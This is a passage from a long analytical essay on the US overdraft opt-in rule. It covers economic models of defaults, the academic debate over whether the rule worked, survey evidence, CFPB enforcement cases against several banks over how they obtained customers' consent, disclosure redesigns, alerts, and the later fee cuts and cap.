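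They illustrate this with a choice between strong and weak protection, such as a long or a short warranty. Weak protection is worth 0 to everyone. Strong protection costs more, so it is worth −10 to 60 percent of people, but it is worth 20 to the rest. Switching from either default lowers a person's payoff by 1. People know these proportions but not which group they belong to.

Suppose weak protection is the default. If learning is cheap, everyone finds out their group, and only the 40 percent who benefit from strong protection switch. If learning is too expensive, people go by the average value of strong protection:

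0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2

This is more than the switching cost of 1, so everyone switches, including the 60 percent for whom switching is a mistake. Making the choice harder to understand has raised the share who leave from 40 to 100 percent, even though people are still acting sensibly given what they know.

How much learning their group is worth to people also depends on the default. If weak protection is the default, someone who learns can expect 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6, compared with 2 − 1 = 1 for switching without learning, so learning is worth up to 6.6. If strong protection is the default, someone who learns can expect 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4, compared with 2 for staying put, so learning is worth only up to 5.4. A default that looks bad on average can therefore prompt people to find out more, but this is not always better, because the time and effort of learning may exceed the benefit.

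The example becomes relevant to protective defaults when people's beliefs are wrong. Suppose strong protection is the default, but people think that 80 percent of them would be better off without it. They now value it at 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −4. Those who don't investigate all leave, which gives them −1, when staying would have given them 2 on average. They think investigating is worth 4.2, so they will refuse to give up 5 to do it. Compared with leaving blindly, it is actually worth 8.4 (7.4 − (−1)).

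In this account, beliefs decide whether a confused person keeps or leaves a default, and a firm can change beliefs more cheaply than it can change the facts. Employees generally trust that an employer's default is good for them, so those who are uninformed tend to stay. Banks presented card coverage as free peace of mind, which may have led many uninformed customers to believe they should leave the default. This accounts for Willis's observation that confusion can work in either direction. It also suggests why the Federal Reserve's separate notice and consent requirements did not work as well as it had hoped. According to Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, the requirements mainly added a little mechanical effort and did not change customers' beliefs.

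Firms can change the mechanical costs too, as banks did with their repeated requests. Some firms offer only "Yes" and "Not now". Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this a negative cost of leaving, because keeping the default takes more effort than giving it up. Online privacy requests often have this effect, and a user who understands nothing about data collection may agree just to make them stop.

The theory also challenges the idea that a default becomes slippery only when someone opposes it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite Vanguard data showing that where workers had to sign up for a retirement plan, participation rose from 32 to 59 percent over their first three years in the job. Under automatic enrollment, 57 percent were saving at more than the default rate after 30 months. But about half of these plans raised the rate automatically each year, and they assume that the 57 percent had gone beyond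 those increases. If that assumption is wrong, some of these savers never left the default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also assert that most of those who left were largely uninformed, but the data show only what people chose. Saving more than the default is also quite different from giving up a protection.

### Were overdraft customers uninformed?

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar apply their model to overdrafts by dividing customers into a majority who rarely overdraw and gain a little from coverage, and a minority who overdraw often and lose a lot. They cite a CFPB estimate that the 8 percent of customers with more than ten overdrafts a year pay 74 percent of the fees. Someone who understood these odds but did not know which group they were in would probably decline coverage, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that many customers who opted in held mistaken beliefs. They acknowledge that others may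 have learned from experience that coverage was worth the fee.

The Center for Responsible Lending's survey fits the model's idea of mistaken beliefs, because customers who opted in to avoid a nonexistent fee for declined cards thought the default was worse than it was.

The pattern of who opted in fits less well. Heavy overdrafters were about four times as likely to opt in as customers with no recent overdrafts or returned payments. Light and heavy overdrafters would have opted in at about the same rate if customers had shared the same beliefs and had not known which group they belonged to. Heavy overdrafters had also paid the fees many times, so they had the best chance to learn what coverage cost. Either many of them knew that they would use it and wanted it, or the banks' extra attention had given them different beliefs. The bank records do not show which, because they do not record what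 customers knew.

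## 2012 to 2019: the case that the rule worked or that customers chose well

If frequent overdrafters understood the price and wanted coverage anyway, their high opt-in rate shows that the rule let them choose. Banks took this view. In American Banker's *Consumers Said to Remain Befuddled on Overdraft Fees*, Nessa Feddis of the American Bankers Association said customers who opt in "know the fees and can opt out at any time".

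The law professor Natasha Sarin, in *Making Consumer Finance Work* (2019), defends the rule on other grounds, arguing that it greatly reduced what customers paid despite some banks' efforts to get around it. Her defense is hard to combine with the banks' because they think customers without coverage have lost something useful, while she counts most of that loss as a benefit of the rule.

### Overdrafts and the alternatives

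G. Michael Flores and Todd Zywicki (2013) made the fullest case that customers chose well, in *Commentary: CFPB Study of Overdraft Programs*. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, published it, and the university's law school, where Zywicki is a professor, also issued it as a working paper. Flores has advised banks on setting up overdraft programs since 1995.

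Their main complaint is that the CFPB called overdrafts costly without asking what else these customers could have done. The agency had pointed out that about 90 percent of banks offering overdraft coverage also offered some kind of linked credit line. Flores and Zywicki reply that frequent overdrafters usually have poor credit and would not qualify. A bank credit line also typically starts at about $2,500, whereas overdraft programs lend $300 to $800. As evidence they cite a June 2011 survey by Raddon Financial Group, which asked customers of one large regional bank where they would turn for emergency funds if they had no overdraft coverage:

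| Without overdraft coverage, they would | Heaviest users | Nonusers |
|---|---|---|
| Not be able to get money | 53% | 16% |
| Take a payday loan | 24% | 6% |
| Transfer money from another account | 13% | 56% |
| Use a credit card | 10% | 26% |

(A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays from the next paycheck, usually at a high price.)

In the same survey, 86 percent of the heaviest users called overdraft coverage "extremely valuable". For them, the alternative to a $35 fee may be an unpaid bill, a disconnected phone or a prescription they cannot collect. Flores and Zywicki therefore do not accept that heavy overdrafters who declined coverage were better off for saving $347 in bank fees over six months. Some may have turned to payday lenders or pawnbrokers, or gone without necessities.

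Flores and Zywicki are right that the CFPB left this out, but their evidence does not fill the gap. They cite research showing that banks earn more from overdrafts in states that ban payday lending, so some people switch between overdrafts and payday loans. But they also say that payday loans may often be cheaper, so a customer who lost card coverage and took out a payday loan instead could have saved money. Missed payments are a more serious worry, but the opt-in rule did not affect checks or scheduled payments, which people mostly used for rent and utilities.

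Their argument thus depends on what people were buying when a card purchase overdrew the account. They analyzed a year of card purchases at IBC Bank, a regional bank in the Southwest, and concluded that most overdrafts were for necessities. Eleven types of merchant accounted for 60 percent of the transactions. But fast food was the most common of the eleven, at 12 percent, and restaurants made up another 7 percent. Without fast food, restaurants and cable television, the figure falls to about 38 percent. The merchant's type also doesn't show whether the customer had cash or another card.

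Flores and Zywicki also calculate that IBC's customers overdrew by $437.6 million that year and paid $58.8 million in fees, which they call a benefit 7.4 times the cost. But customers had to repay the $437.6 million, so it measures how much they borrowed, not how much they gained. The fees came to about 13 percent of the amount borrowed, and about 20 percent for card purchases and cash withdrawals.

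The Raddon survey has limits too. It covers one bank's customers, and Flores and Zywicki cite it from private files, so outsiders cannot easily check it. It asked about overdraft coverage in general, including checks. The Center for Responsible Lending objected that industry surveys of this kind probably measure how well the marketing worked.

Flores and Zywicki also write that the rule "required consumers to make a choice", and that one could regard this choice as rational. But the rule treated silence as a refusal, and only some banks forced customers to answer. Flores and Zywicki cite surveys by the consulting firm Moebs Services in which three quarters of customers, and nearly everyone who overdrew ten or more times a year, had opted in. Paul Ohm had used nearly identical figures to warn about firms' power over their customers, and the opt-in rate alone doesn't show which interpretation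 is right.

### What happened when fee caps ended

Better evidence on how limits affect poorer customers comes from an earlier change in the law. Around 2000, Alaska, Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee capped overdraft fees. In 2001 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates nationally chartered banks, made clear that these banks did not have to obey state caps, though state-chartered banks still did.

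Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan (2021), in *Who Pays the Price?*, used this difference to measure the effect of the caps. They compared how overdraft terms changed at national and state-chartered banks within the four states, which removes the effect of local conditions. They then compared this gap with the gap in other states, which removes the effect of nationwide trends at national banks. To study who had a bank account, they compared low-income households in the affected states with those elsewhere.

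Once the caps no longer applied, national banks raised their overdraft fees by 10 percent relative to state-chartered banks. They also became 20 percent more likely to offer overdraft coverage and cut their minimum balance requirements by at least 30 percent. The rate of returned checks in the affected states fell by 15 percent, and the share of low-income households with a checking account rose by 10 percent. The increase in account ownership lasted, and the new account holders' credit scores and debts did not get worse. Dlugosz and colleagues conclude that fee caps keep some poor households out of the banking system.

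This is a real drawback, and it bears directly on the idea of limiting overdraft fees as the US limited over-limit fees on credit cards. It is weaker evidence about the opt-in rule, which did not limit fees and left coverage available to anyone who asked. The state caps also applied to overdrafts by check, where a refusal costs the customer most, and the study ends in 2003, when people paid by check far more often.

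Limits on fees have had different effects in other markets. Sarin reports a study in which Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer credit cards, whose penalty fees were limited by the Credit CARD Act, with small-business cards, whose fees were not. They estimated that the law saved consumers nearly $12 billion a year and found no offsetting rise in interest rates or fall in available credit.

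Dlugosz and colleagues take the lasting rise in account ownership as a sign that new customers valued their accounts after learning what they cost. That is reasonable, but people may keep an account they need for wages and bills while disliking its overdraft fees. Dlugosz and colleagues acknowledge that inattentive customers may not have benefited. On Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, they wrote that they were not calling high overdraft fees good for depositors, and suggested transparency and competition as better ways to lower fees.

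### Sarin's case that the rule worked

Sarin's article covers three reforms, and its data include card-processing fees in 40,000 zip codes, weekly account fees at 58,000 bank branches and the quarterly filings of 4,800 bank holding companies. The zip-code data concern the Durbin Amendment, a 2010 law that capped what merchants pay large banks when a customer uses a debit card. For overdrafts, she mainly adds up one line in the banks' filings, "service charges on deposit accounts", across all banks and compares the totals before and after the rule.

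These charges rose by more than 90 percent between 1999 and 2009. In the year after the Federal Reserve changed the default, they fell by 14 percent (Sarin sometimes gives 15), and banks did not recover the loss. These charges also include monthly account fees and other fees. Overdraft and NSF fees made up about 74 percent of the total in 2006, so if they caused the whole fall, they fell by roughly 19 percent (14 ÷ 0.74). Sarin thinks the true fall was larger, because monthly fees rose in the same period and would have hidden part of it. She also reports that the share of accounts that banks could charge for card overdrafts fell from 100 percent to 16 percent.

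Her explanation is that customers notice some prices and overlook others. They compare monthly fees when they choose a bank but rarely think about overdraft fees, so banks compete on the monthly fee and make their money on overdrafts. She illustrates this with a made-up bank, which she calls Sneaky Bank. It spends $100 to provide an account, charges everyone $90, and collects another $20 in overdraft fees from customers who are not paying attention. If half the customers are inattentive, the bank breaks even:

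0.5 × $90 + 0.5 × ($90 + $20) = $100

An honest rival that charged everyone $100 would attract nobody. Attentive customers already pay only $90, and inattentive ones think they do.

If a regulator bans the $20 fee and competition has already driven the bank's profit to zero, the bank must raise the monthly price to $100. Customers as a group save nothing, but the inattentive stop paying for the attentive, who tend to be richer. If the bank was earning more than its costs, it may instead accept a lower profit, because a higher visible price would drive customers away. Sarin believes this happened with overdrafts. Her example is the $5 monthly fee for using a debit card that Bank of America proposed after the Durbin Amendment. Over 200,000 people signed a petition against it, the number of customers closing accounts rose by more than 20 percent from the year before, and the bank dropped the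 plan.

To check whether banks made up for lost overdraft income elsewhere, Sarin looked at free checking accounts, which became much rarer after 2010. They disappeared mainly at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. She blames the Durbin Amendment because its cap applied only to those banks, while the opt-in rule applied to every bank. This is her best evidence on overdrafts because it compares different banks, but small banks may have lost less overdraft income to the opt-in rule. Community banks that offered the opt-in reported an average opt-in rate of 60 percent, so many of them may have kept much of that income.

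Her 14 percent estimate has no comparison group like the small-business cards in the credit card study, so it includes the effects of the recession and everything else that changed that year. Flores and Zywicki report that service charges at community banks had been falling since 2008, before the rule. Sarin herself says it is difficult to separate the rule's effects from those of the Durbin Amendment. The fall in revenue is well documented, but the share the rule caused is uncertain.

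In a 2018 draft, *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation*, Sarin called the view that banks had defeated the rule "overly pessimistic". The published article calls Willis's reading wrong and the rule "a resounding success". Sarin says Willis relied on anecdotes about aggressive banks and that most institutions moved away from overdrafts. Bank of America dropped the fee on card purchases, Citibank did not charge it, and JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo waived it on small ones. Together these four banks held more than 40 percent of US deposits.

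This list is less convincing than it looks. Citibank had never charged the fee, so the rule cannot have caused its policy. Chase still charged for larger card overdrafts and had campaigned hard for consent in 2010. Flores and Zywicki cite Chase's report that 53 percent of its regular overdrafters had opted in. Willis's account of the campaign for consent therefore applies to at least one of the country's largest banks.

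### Did people know they had opted in?

Customers who made an informed choice should know that they made one. In spring 2012, researchers working for Pew screened 6,043 adults and interviewed the 606 who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year for using a debit card. *Overdraft America* (Pew Center on the States, 2012) reports that 54 percent of them said they had not, as far as they knew, chosen to sign up for overdraft coverage, 37 percent said they had, and 8 percent did not know. The margin of error was about four percentage points.

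Besides people who had forgotten, the 54 percent may include joint account holders who answered truthfully because the other holder had opted in for both. Others may have paid a fee for a check and blamed a card purchase made the same day. These explanations do not strengthen the argument that customers can revoke their consent whenever they like, because people who do not know they have coverage have no reason to cancel it.

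Pew also asked these 606 people to imagine buying something in a store with a debit card, without knowing that their account held too little money. Seventy-five percent, slightly below the figure Willis gives, would rather have the purchase denied than pay a fee of about $35, and 18 percent would rather pay. A majority preferred the denial no matter how often they had overdrawn, although few of the 606 can have had more than ten overdrafts in the year. Only 7 percent said they had overdrawn on purpose.

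Overdrawing by mistake fits poorly with the idea that customers were choosing a short-term loan. Opting in could still have been sensible, since people also insure themselves against accidents. But insured people usually want the insurance to pay out, whereas most of these customers would have preferred the bank to decline the purchase.

Pew's result does not necessarily contradict the Raddon survey, in which 86 percent found coverage extremely valuable. Raddon asked customers how valuable overdraft coverage was in general, while Pew asked about one ordinary purchase in a store. Someone could want coverage for a car repair and not for lunch. The opt-in did not let customers make that distinction, because a single consent covered every card purchase and cash withdrawal the bank was willing to pay.

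The most useful check would compare customers' answers about whether they opted in with the bank's records of when and how they consented, but nobody has published one. It would separate customers who forgot they had opted in from those whose bank had no valid consent. Asking the same customers what a declined purchase costs would show how many understood the choice.

### Preference or inertia

Customers at the CFPB's study banks very rarely changed their opt-in status. Flores and Zywicki assume that frequent users know the product best, so in their view a customer who pays a dozen fees and keeps the coverage must think it worth the price. Dlugosz and colleagues similarly take the opt-in rate among frequent overdrafters as a sign that these customers valued the credit, at least when they signed up.

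But once customers have opted in, they keep coverage by doing nothing, so those who stay opted in may be as passive as the workers who stayed at a 3 percent savings rate. Customers who never opted in may be just as passive, so their inaction does not prove that they preferred to have purchases declined.

*Overdrawn* (2014), Pew Charitable Trusts' report on its repeat survey in late 2013, gives some evidence of dissatisfaction. Among people who had paid a card overdraft fee, 19 percent said they had dropped overdraft coverage in response to such fees, and 28 percent said they had closed a checking account. Closing an account means moving wages and bills elsewhere, whereas a phone call would have ended the card fees. Some who closed accounts may have been angry at the bank or have paid most of their fees on checks, but others probably did not know they could turn card coverage off. The 19 percent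 figure is hard to reconcile with the bank records, which show hardly any changes. However, those records cover a shorter period and different customers, and some people may have told Pew about steps they had only meant to take.

Sarin cites an experiment in which Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that people who answered survey questions about overdrafts were less likely to pay an overdraft fee that month. Those who answered several such surveys overdrew less for up to two years. The questions changed neither the price nor the customers' need for credit, so some of the earlier overdrafts must have come from not thinking about them. This supports the alerts that Sarin recommends. It does not show that every frequent overdrafter was inattentive, and those who continued to overdraw may have needed the money.

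Sarin writes that heavy overdrafters may have opted in because banks targeted them or because they like the product, and that it is hard to tell these explanations apart. She quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who finds it plausible that opting in is a good idea for frequent overdrafters, since they might otherwise have to borrow elsewhere at a similar or higher price.

A bank could test whether heavy overdrafters want coverage or keep it through inertia by ending it for a random selection of opted-in customers and telling them how to get it back with one tap. If most heavy overdrafters restored it within a few weeks, after some declined purchases, that would be good evidence that they wanted it; otherwise, inertia had been keeping them in. Comparing these customers' payday loans, late fees and missed bills with those of customers who kept coverage throughout would also test Flores and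 Zywicki's claim that the alternatives to overdraft are worse.

### No rule or the rule's own aim

Sarin asks whether customers paid less after the rule than before it, while Willis asks whether the default protected the people it was meant for. A rough calculation from the CFPB's 2013 study shows that these questions can have different answers.

Take a bank with 1,000 accounts that opted in at the same rates as those at the study banks. For each level of past use, the CFPB estimated how much less an account paid over six months if its holder did not opt in. Multiplying this by the number of accounts gives the total saved, and applying it to the accounts that opted in gives the amount their holders could have saved:

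| Overdrafts and returned payments, January to June 2010 | Estimated saving per account | Accounts not opted in | Total saved | Accounts opted in | Saving they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $47 | 75 | $3,525 | 28 | $1,316 |
| 4 to 10 | $120 | 37 | $4,440 | 19 | $2,280 |
| More than 10 | $347 | 17 | $5,899 | 14 | $4,858 |
| All three groups | | 129 | $13,864 | 61 | $8,454 |

These customers saved about $13,900 in six months compared with having no rule. That supports Sarin, and the 17 heavy overdrafters who kept the default gained the most. But if all 190 customers had kept the default, they would have saved about $22,300, so the rule achieved about 62 percent of the possible savings. More than half of the shortfall came from the 14 heavy overdrafters who opted in. This supports Willis, because those customers remained as exposed as before.

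The calculation assumes that people who opted in would have saved as much as those who did not, although some of them would probably have overdrawn more anyway. It also leaves out accounts with no overdrafts in the first half of 2010 and counts every avoided fee as a gain, which Flores and Zywicki would dispute. It illustrates how the rule could lower total fees while leaving many of the heaviest users unprotected. This helps explain why, in Sarin's figures, the share of accounts that banks could charge fell by 84 percent but their revenue fell by only 14 percent. The revenue figure includes many fees the rule did not cover, and the customers who paid the most were the most likely to remain chargeable.

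The Federal Reserve's aims do not settle which comparison is right. It expected the default to help people caught in a cycle of fees, and by that test the rule worked for a little over half of the heavy overdrafters at the study banks. It also wanted customers to make informed decisions, and Pew's surveys suggest that many did not. It set no target for fees or for the number of opt-ins. Sarin also compares the rule with a complete ban on overdraft coverage, which the law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes had discussed as an alternative. A ban would have protected the 14 heavy overdrafters but taken coverage away from any of them who wanted it.

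Better data could at least show how much the rule reduced fees. Sarin's estimate lacks a comparison group, and banks such as Citibank could be one, because they had never charged for card overdrafts and so had no card fees for the rule to remove. Researchers would need each bank's overdraft revenue before and after 2010, preferably split by how often customers overdrew. Public filings don't include the earlier figures, because banks did not have to report overdraft fees separately until 2015.

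## 2015 to 2026: enforcement, alerts, fee cuts and a repealed cap

The CFPB first fined a bank for breaking the opt-in rule in April 2015, almost five years after the rule took effect. Four later cases also concerned how banks had obtained consent. They describe what employees told customers when asking them to opt in, which the account records used in the CFPB's studies could not show.

### Fees without consent

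The first case was against Regions Bank, which had about 1,700 branches in 16 states. Regions let customers link a checking account to savings or a line of credit to cover shortfalls. When the linked account also ran out, Regions still paid card purchases and cash withdrawals and charged up to $36 for each, although it had never asked these customers to opt in. According to the CFPB, an internal review found the problem 13 months after banks had to comply with the rule, but Regions kept charging the fees for almost another year. Regions refunded about $49 million to hundreds of thousands of customers and paid a $7.5 million fine, which would have been larger if the bank had not reported itself.

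Regions broke the rule by charging overdraft fees without first getting customers to opt in. It was still doing this in spring 2012, when Pew was interviewing people who had paid such fees, so some of those who said they had never opted in may have been right. One bank's mistake cannot explain why more than half of Pew's respondents said this, but it shows that poor memory is not the whole explanation.

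From 2010 to 2014, Santander Bank used a telemarketing company to sell its card overdraft coverage, and paid the company a higher hourly rate when it hit sales targets. The agency's announcement, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Orders Santander Bank to Pay $10 Million Fine*, describes telemarketers who told customers that "this is not a sales call" and that they were calling because the bank had changed its name. Some suggested that coverage was free, or that the bank would charge for card overdrafts whether or not the customer signed up. Others asked for the last four digits of customers' Social Security numbers and then enrolled them without asking. Telemarketers also enrolled some people who had said no and only wanted more information.

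The 2016 order prohibited Santander from setting employees opt-in targets or paying them for opt-ins. It also required the bank to contact everyone the telemarketer had enrolled, ask whether they wanted coverage, and stop charging those who did not say yes. This restored the protective default for those customers, much like the test of inertia suggested in the previous section. Their answers would have shown how many wanted coverage when asked properly.

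### What TCF learned from its own test

The CFPB's best-documented case is its lawsuit against TCF National Bank, which had about 360 branches, mostly in the Midwest. TCF earned little from credit cards and mortgages and depended on fees more than most banks its size. In late 2009 it estimated that the new rule put $182 million of its annual revenue at risk. The CFPB's complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. TCF National Bank*, filed in January 2017, quotes internal documents and the testimony of former employees. TCF later settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

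According to the complaint, TCF tested different ways of asking for consent before the rule took effect. When customers decided while looking at the required notice, 33 percent opted in, compared with 77 percent when they decided later, while agreeing to the other terms of the account.

This test comes closer than anything else in the public record to isolating the effect of a particular tactic, which none of the evidence Willis collected did. But the second method changed two things at once. The notice was no longer in front of the customer, and the question came among others that the customer had to accept. The complaint does not give the number of customers in the test or explain how TCF assigned them to the two methods, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. An internal memorandum recorded that the test went well "when we didn't over-explain it."

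TCF built its account-opening process on the second method. An employee handed the customer the notice, called it the federally prescribed notice about overdrafts, and put it in a folder with other papers. The employee then printed the account agreement, and the customer had to initial four sections of it to get the account. The overdraft choice came next, and the customer initialed it the same way. TCF gave employees a script for this section alone. They were to tell customers that "you are allowing TCF to authorize and pay overdrafts" on cash-machine and everyday card transactions, and that checks were unaffected. The script did not mention fees. Former employees testified that many customers thought they had to initial this section too.

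If a customer hesitated, employees described an emergency. One former employee's example was a driver stranded in a Minnesota winter with $50 in the account and an $80 service call to pay for. TCF discouraged examples that showed the downside of opting in, such as a $37 fee on a $4 purchase.

TCF phoned existing customers about "upcoming changes" that would limit the use of their card. The caller asked whether they would like it to continue working as it did today, and TCF treated a yes as a wish to opt in. In most versions of the call, the employee then read out a short disclosure that included the fee and asked the customer to confirm. Some scripts called for the disclosure only if the customer wanted to hear it. The CFPB argued that this question turned an opt-in into an opt-out, because customers had to ask for a change to avoid the fees. Willis had described the same appeal to keeping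 things as they were, based on press reports. The TCF executive in charge confirmed the reasoning behind it, testifying that customers usually disliked any change to their account.

In 2010, TCF branch managers could earn up to $7,000 in bonuses for opt-ins. TCF phased out these bonuses in early 2011, but some regional managers then required staff to get at least 80 percent of new customers to opt in. One former employee testified that TCF put her on probation because only about half of her new customers opted in. The director of TCF's Michigan branches, where the average opt-in rate was 78 percent, wrote that two branch managers had rates of about 58 percent because they explained the choice at too much length.

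By mid-2014 about 66 percent of TCF's checking customers had opted in, more than triple the average at other banks. The CFPB attributed this to the sales campaign. The Michigan figure suggests that the short script explains only part of it, since more than half of the new customers at the two branches still opted in after a long explanation. But those customers also made their choice at the end of a series of compulsory items.

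Although TCF persuaded two thirds of its customers to opt in, its chief executive acknowledged that its fees and service charges had fallen since the rule took effect, but by less than at most competitors. This fits Sarin's view that the default reduced what customers paid.

### Consent without understanding

TCF, supported by 14 bankers' associations, asked the court to dismiss the case. In September 2017, Judge Paul Magnuson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of it continue. His ruling matters beyond TCF because it separates the opt-in rule from general consumer finance law.

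The judge rejected TCF's argument that it could not have deceived anyone because every new customer had received the official notice. A bank can give an accurate notice and still leave a misleading overall impression, and he thought the CFPB had plausibly alleged that TCF did so by putting the notice aside and then placing the choice among compulsory items. The claims of deceptive and abusive conduct toward new customers therefore survived, but only for actions from July 21, 2011, when the law behind those claims took effect.

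The judge dismissed the claims under the opt-in rule. The CFPB had argued that customers cannot consent to something they do not understand. He answered that the rule requires "affirmative consent" and that the CFPB was trying to add a requirement of informed consent. He read the rule's "reasonable opportunity" to consent as covering only the means of answering, such as a form or a telephone line. On this reading, a bank complies if it delivers the notice, gets the customer's agreement and sends a confirmation, even if the customer doesn't understand what they agreed to. This is a narrow reading of a rule that the Federal Reserve adopted to give people a meaningful choice, but the text supports it. The judge also pointed out that a separate law already prohibited deception.

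The ruling also removed the telephone campaign from the case, because the CFPB had challenged TCF's treatment of existing customers only under the opt-in rule and the court dismissed those claims. The 2011 cutoff also excluded 2010, the year the rule was introduced and TCF paid its bonuses. The decision did not bind other courts, but it shows how little the rule by itself could do about the 2010 campaign.

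TCF settled in July 2018, agreeing to return $25 million to customers and pay a $5 million penalty, adjusted for $3 million it was paying to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, according to the CFPB's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Settles With TCF National Bank* (2018). In American Banker's *CFPB orders TCF to refund consumers for overdraft charges*, TCF stressed that the Comptroller's order had found that it complied with the technical requirements of the opt-in rule. The $25 million was about 14 percent of the revenue the bank had once thought it could lose in a year.

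### The order of question and notice

TD Bank, a much larger bank with about $355 billion in assets, made a mistake that counts even under the narrow reading. The CFPB's order, *In the Matter of TD Bank, N.A.* (2020), found that branch employees described card coverage aloud, asked new customers whether they wanted it, and recorded the answer in a computer. They printed the required notice only at the end, with the customer's answer already marked. Customers had to sign this form to open the account, whether they had accepted or declined coverage. Anyone who changed their mind after reading it had to ask for a different form.

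The rule requires banks to give the notice before customers consent, so the CFPB concluded that neither the spoken answer nor the signature counted as consent. TD also opened accounts at colleges and workplaces, where its employees often did not bring the notice. Managers told staff to present coverage as free, or as a feature that came with the account. A customer had complained of a "free" offer from TD in 2010, and the order covers accounts that customers opened from 2014 to 2018. TD neither admitted nor denied the findings.

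*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Announces Settlement with TD Bank* reports refunds of about $97 million for 1.42 million customers, plus a $25 million penalty. The refunds average about $68 per customer, or roughly two $35 fees. The average is low partly because of how the order calculated refunds. A customer who never canceled coverage and overdrew repeatedly would get back the fees from the first time the account went below zero until the balance recovered, and usually nothing for later episodes. The customers who had paid the most therefore recovered the smallest share of their fees. The formula makes sense if people learn from their first fees what coverage costs and then choose to keep it, but it leaves out most of the harm if they keep it through inertia or don't know they can cancel.

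Branch employees at Atlantic Union Bank, in Virginia, also asked customers for a spoken yes before giving them the written notice, and employees who enrolled people by phone did not clearly explain what the service covered. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Atlantic Union Bank to pay $6.2M for its unlawful overdraft opt-in practices* (2023) dates these practices to 2017 through 2020, so they continued after the TCF lawsuit and settlement.

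| Bank | Year of action | Main failure | Refunds | CFPB penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 2015 | Never asked customers with linked accounts | about $49 million | $7.5 million |
| Santander | 2016 | Telemarketer misled customers or enrolled them without consent | none announced | $10 million |
| TCF | 2017, settled 2018 | Allegedly hid the fees and made the choice look compulsory | $25 million | $5 million, before adjustment |
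| TD Bank | 2020 | Asked before giving the notice, then printed a pre-marked form | about $97 million | $25 million |
| Atlantic Union | 2023 | Asked before giving the notice | at least $5 million | $1.2 million |

The refunds total about $176 million, slightly less than the annual revenue that TCF alone had considered at risk. Enforcement may also have discouraged other banks from similar practices, an effect this total doesn't measure. But the affected customers got back only some of their fees, years after paying them.

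### A better form

The CFPB also tried to improve the notice. In August 2017, on the day it released the study by Low and colleagues, the CFPB (2017) published four one-page designs that it had developed through interviews with consumers. They set out the size of the fee and when the bank could charge it, and made clear that coverage was optional and that the choice did not affect checks. The agency planned to test the designs more widely and to let banks fill in their own terms online and download the finished form for free. According to *CFPB Releases Four Prototype Overdraft Disclosure Forms* (2017), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the designs were meant to replace Model Form A-9, the notice the Federal Reserve had issued with the rule.

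National Law Review's *CFPB releases new prototype overdraft disclosures* criticized the designs as one-sided, noting that one gave an example of what overdraft fees cost but did not mention what a declined purchase might cost. Three of the designs included a box for keeping the default, and the article also warned that a customer who left it empty might seem to have refused coverage for checks and scheduled payments too. The original slip had a similar line for declining.

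The project soon stalled. *CFPB unveils overdraft disclosure prototypes*, from the credit union trade association NAFCU, reported that the agency's director, Richard Cordray, was not proposing to change the rule and had no date for doing so. The American Bankers Association then opposed even further testing, arguing in ABA Banking Journal (2018) that the CFPB had no evidence that customers lacked the information to choose well. Pew's surveys and the Center for Responsible Lending's poll were such evidence, although neither tested the form itself. In May 2019, with no new form in place, the agency opened a general review of the rule and invited comments in *Overdraft Rule Review Pursuant to the Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2019).

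The TCF case suggests that a clearer notice would have made little difference at a bank that put it straight into a folder. Former employees testified that the vast majority of new customers never looked at the notice. In TCF's own test, customers who had the existing form in front of them when they decided were less than half as likely to opt in as those who decided later. If that result is reliable, requiring customers to decide with the notice in front of them would probably have protected more people than making it clearer.

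### Warnings when the money runs out

A notice at account opening comes long before any overdraft, while text alerts reach people when they can still act. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks' treatment of customers, studied two ways of providing alerts. It first looked at customers who had signed up for alerts or a mobile banking app, and estimated that either one lowered unarranged overdraft charges by 5 to 8 percent. However, few people sign up for alerts on their own, and those who do may already be watching their balance.

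The regulator then ran experiments at large banks that automatically enrolled randomly chosen customers in alerts. Charges for unarranged overdrafts and returned payments fell by roughly a fifth. Because customers were chosen at random, this is much better evidence than the earlier comparison. The alerts worked because customers could often move money into the account in time to avoid the charge, so they would do less for people with no money to move. Warnings sent sooner, when the balance was only low, added no clear benefit.

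Automatic enrollment in alerts is also a protective default, and a bank has less opportunity to campaign against it. Alerts are free and customers give up nothing to keep them, so a bank cannot easily present the default as a loss.

An experiment at a Turkish bank shows that a message can also increase borrowing. The bank sent different messages to groups of its customers. Customers told that overdrafts were available, with no mention of the price, overdrew more. Those offered a large discount on overdraft interest overdrew less, probably because the offer reminded them that overdrafts cost money. Both effects faded after the messages stopped. Many of the US banks' advertisements in 2010 had also left out the price.

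### Lower fees, and a cap that never took effect

The largest reduction in overdraft fees since 2010 required no choice by customers. From 2021, several large banks cut or abolished their fees. Capital One and Citibank ended overdraft fees, and Bank of America lowered its fee from $35 to $10. According to the CFPB, revenue from overdraft and NSF fees at the banks that report it fell from about $12 billion in 2019 to under $6 billion in 2023.

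By comparison, Sarin's estimate for the opt-in rule works out to a fall of roughly 19 percent in these fees. Neither fall has a single proven cause. Banks made the later cuts under pressure from regulators and from online competitors that charged no such fees, and pandemic payments had raised many customers' balances. But lower fees helped heavy overdrafters who had opted in years earlier and never reconsidered, which the opt-in rule could not do.

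In September 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that a bank may be breaking the law if it cannot prove that a customer opted in, for example with a signed form or a recording of the call. The guidance addressed disputes between banks and customers who denied having opted in. The agency withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule for banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. They could charge $5 for an overdraft, charge enough to cover their costs, or treat overdrafts as loans and follow ordinary lending rules. Unlike the opt-in rule, this one covered checks and scheduled payments. It resembled the limits on credit card over-limit fees that had removed most issuers' reason to seek consent.

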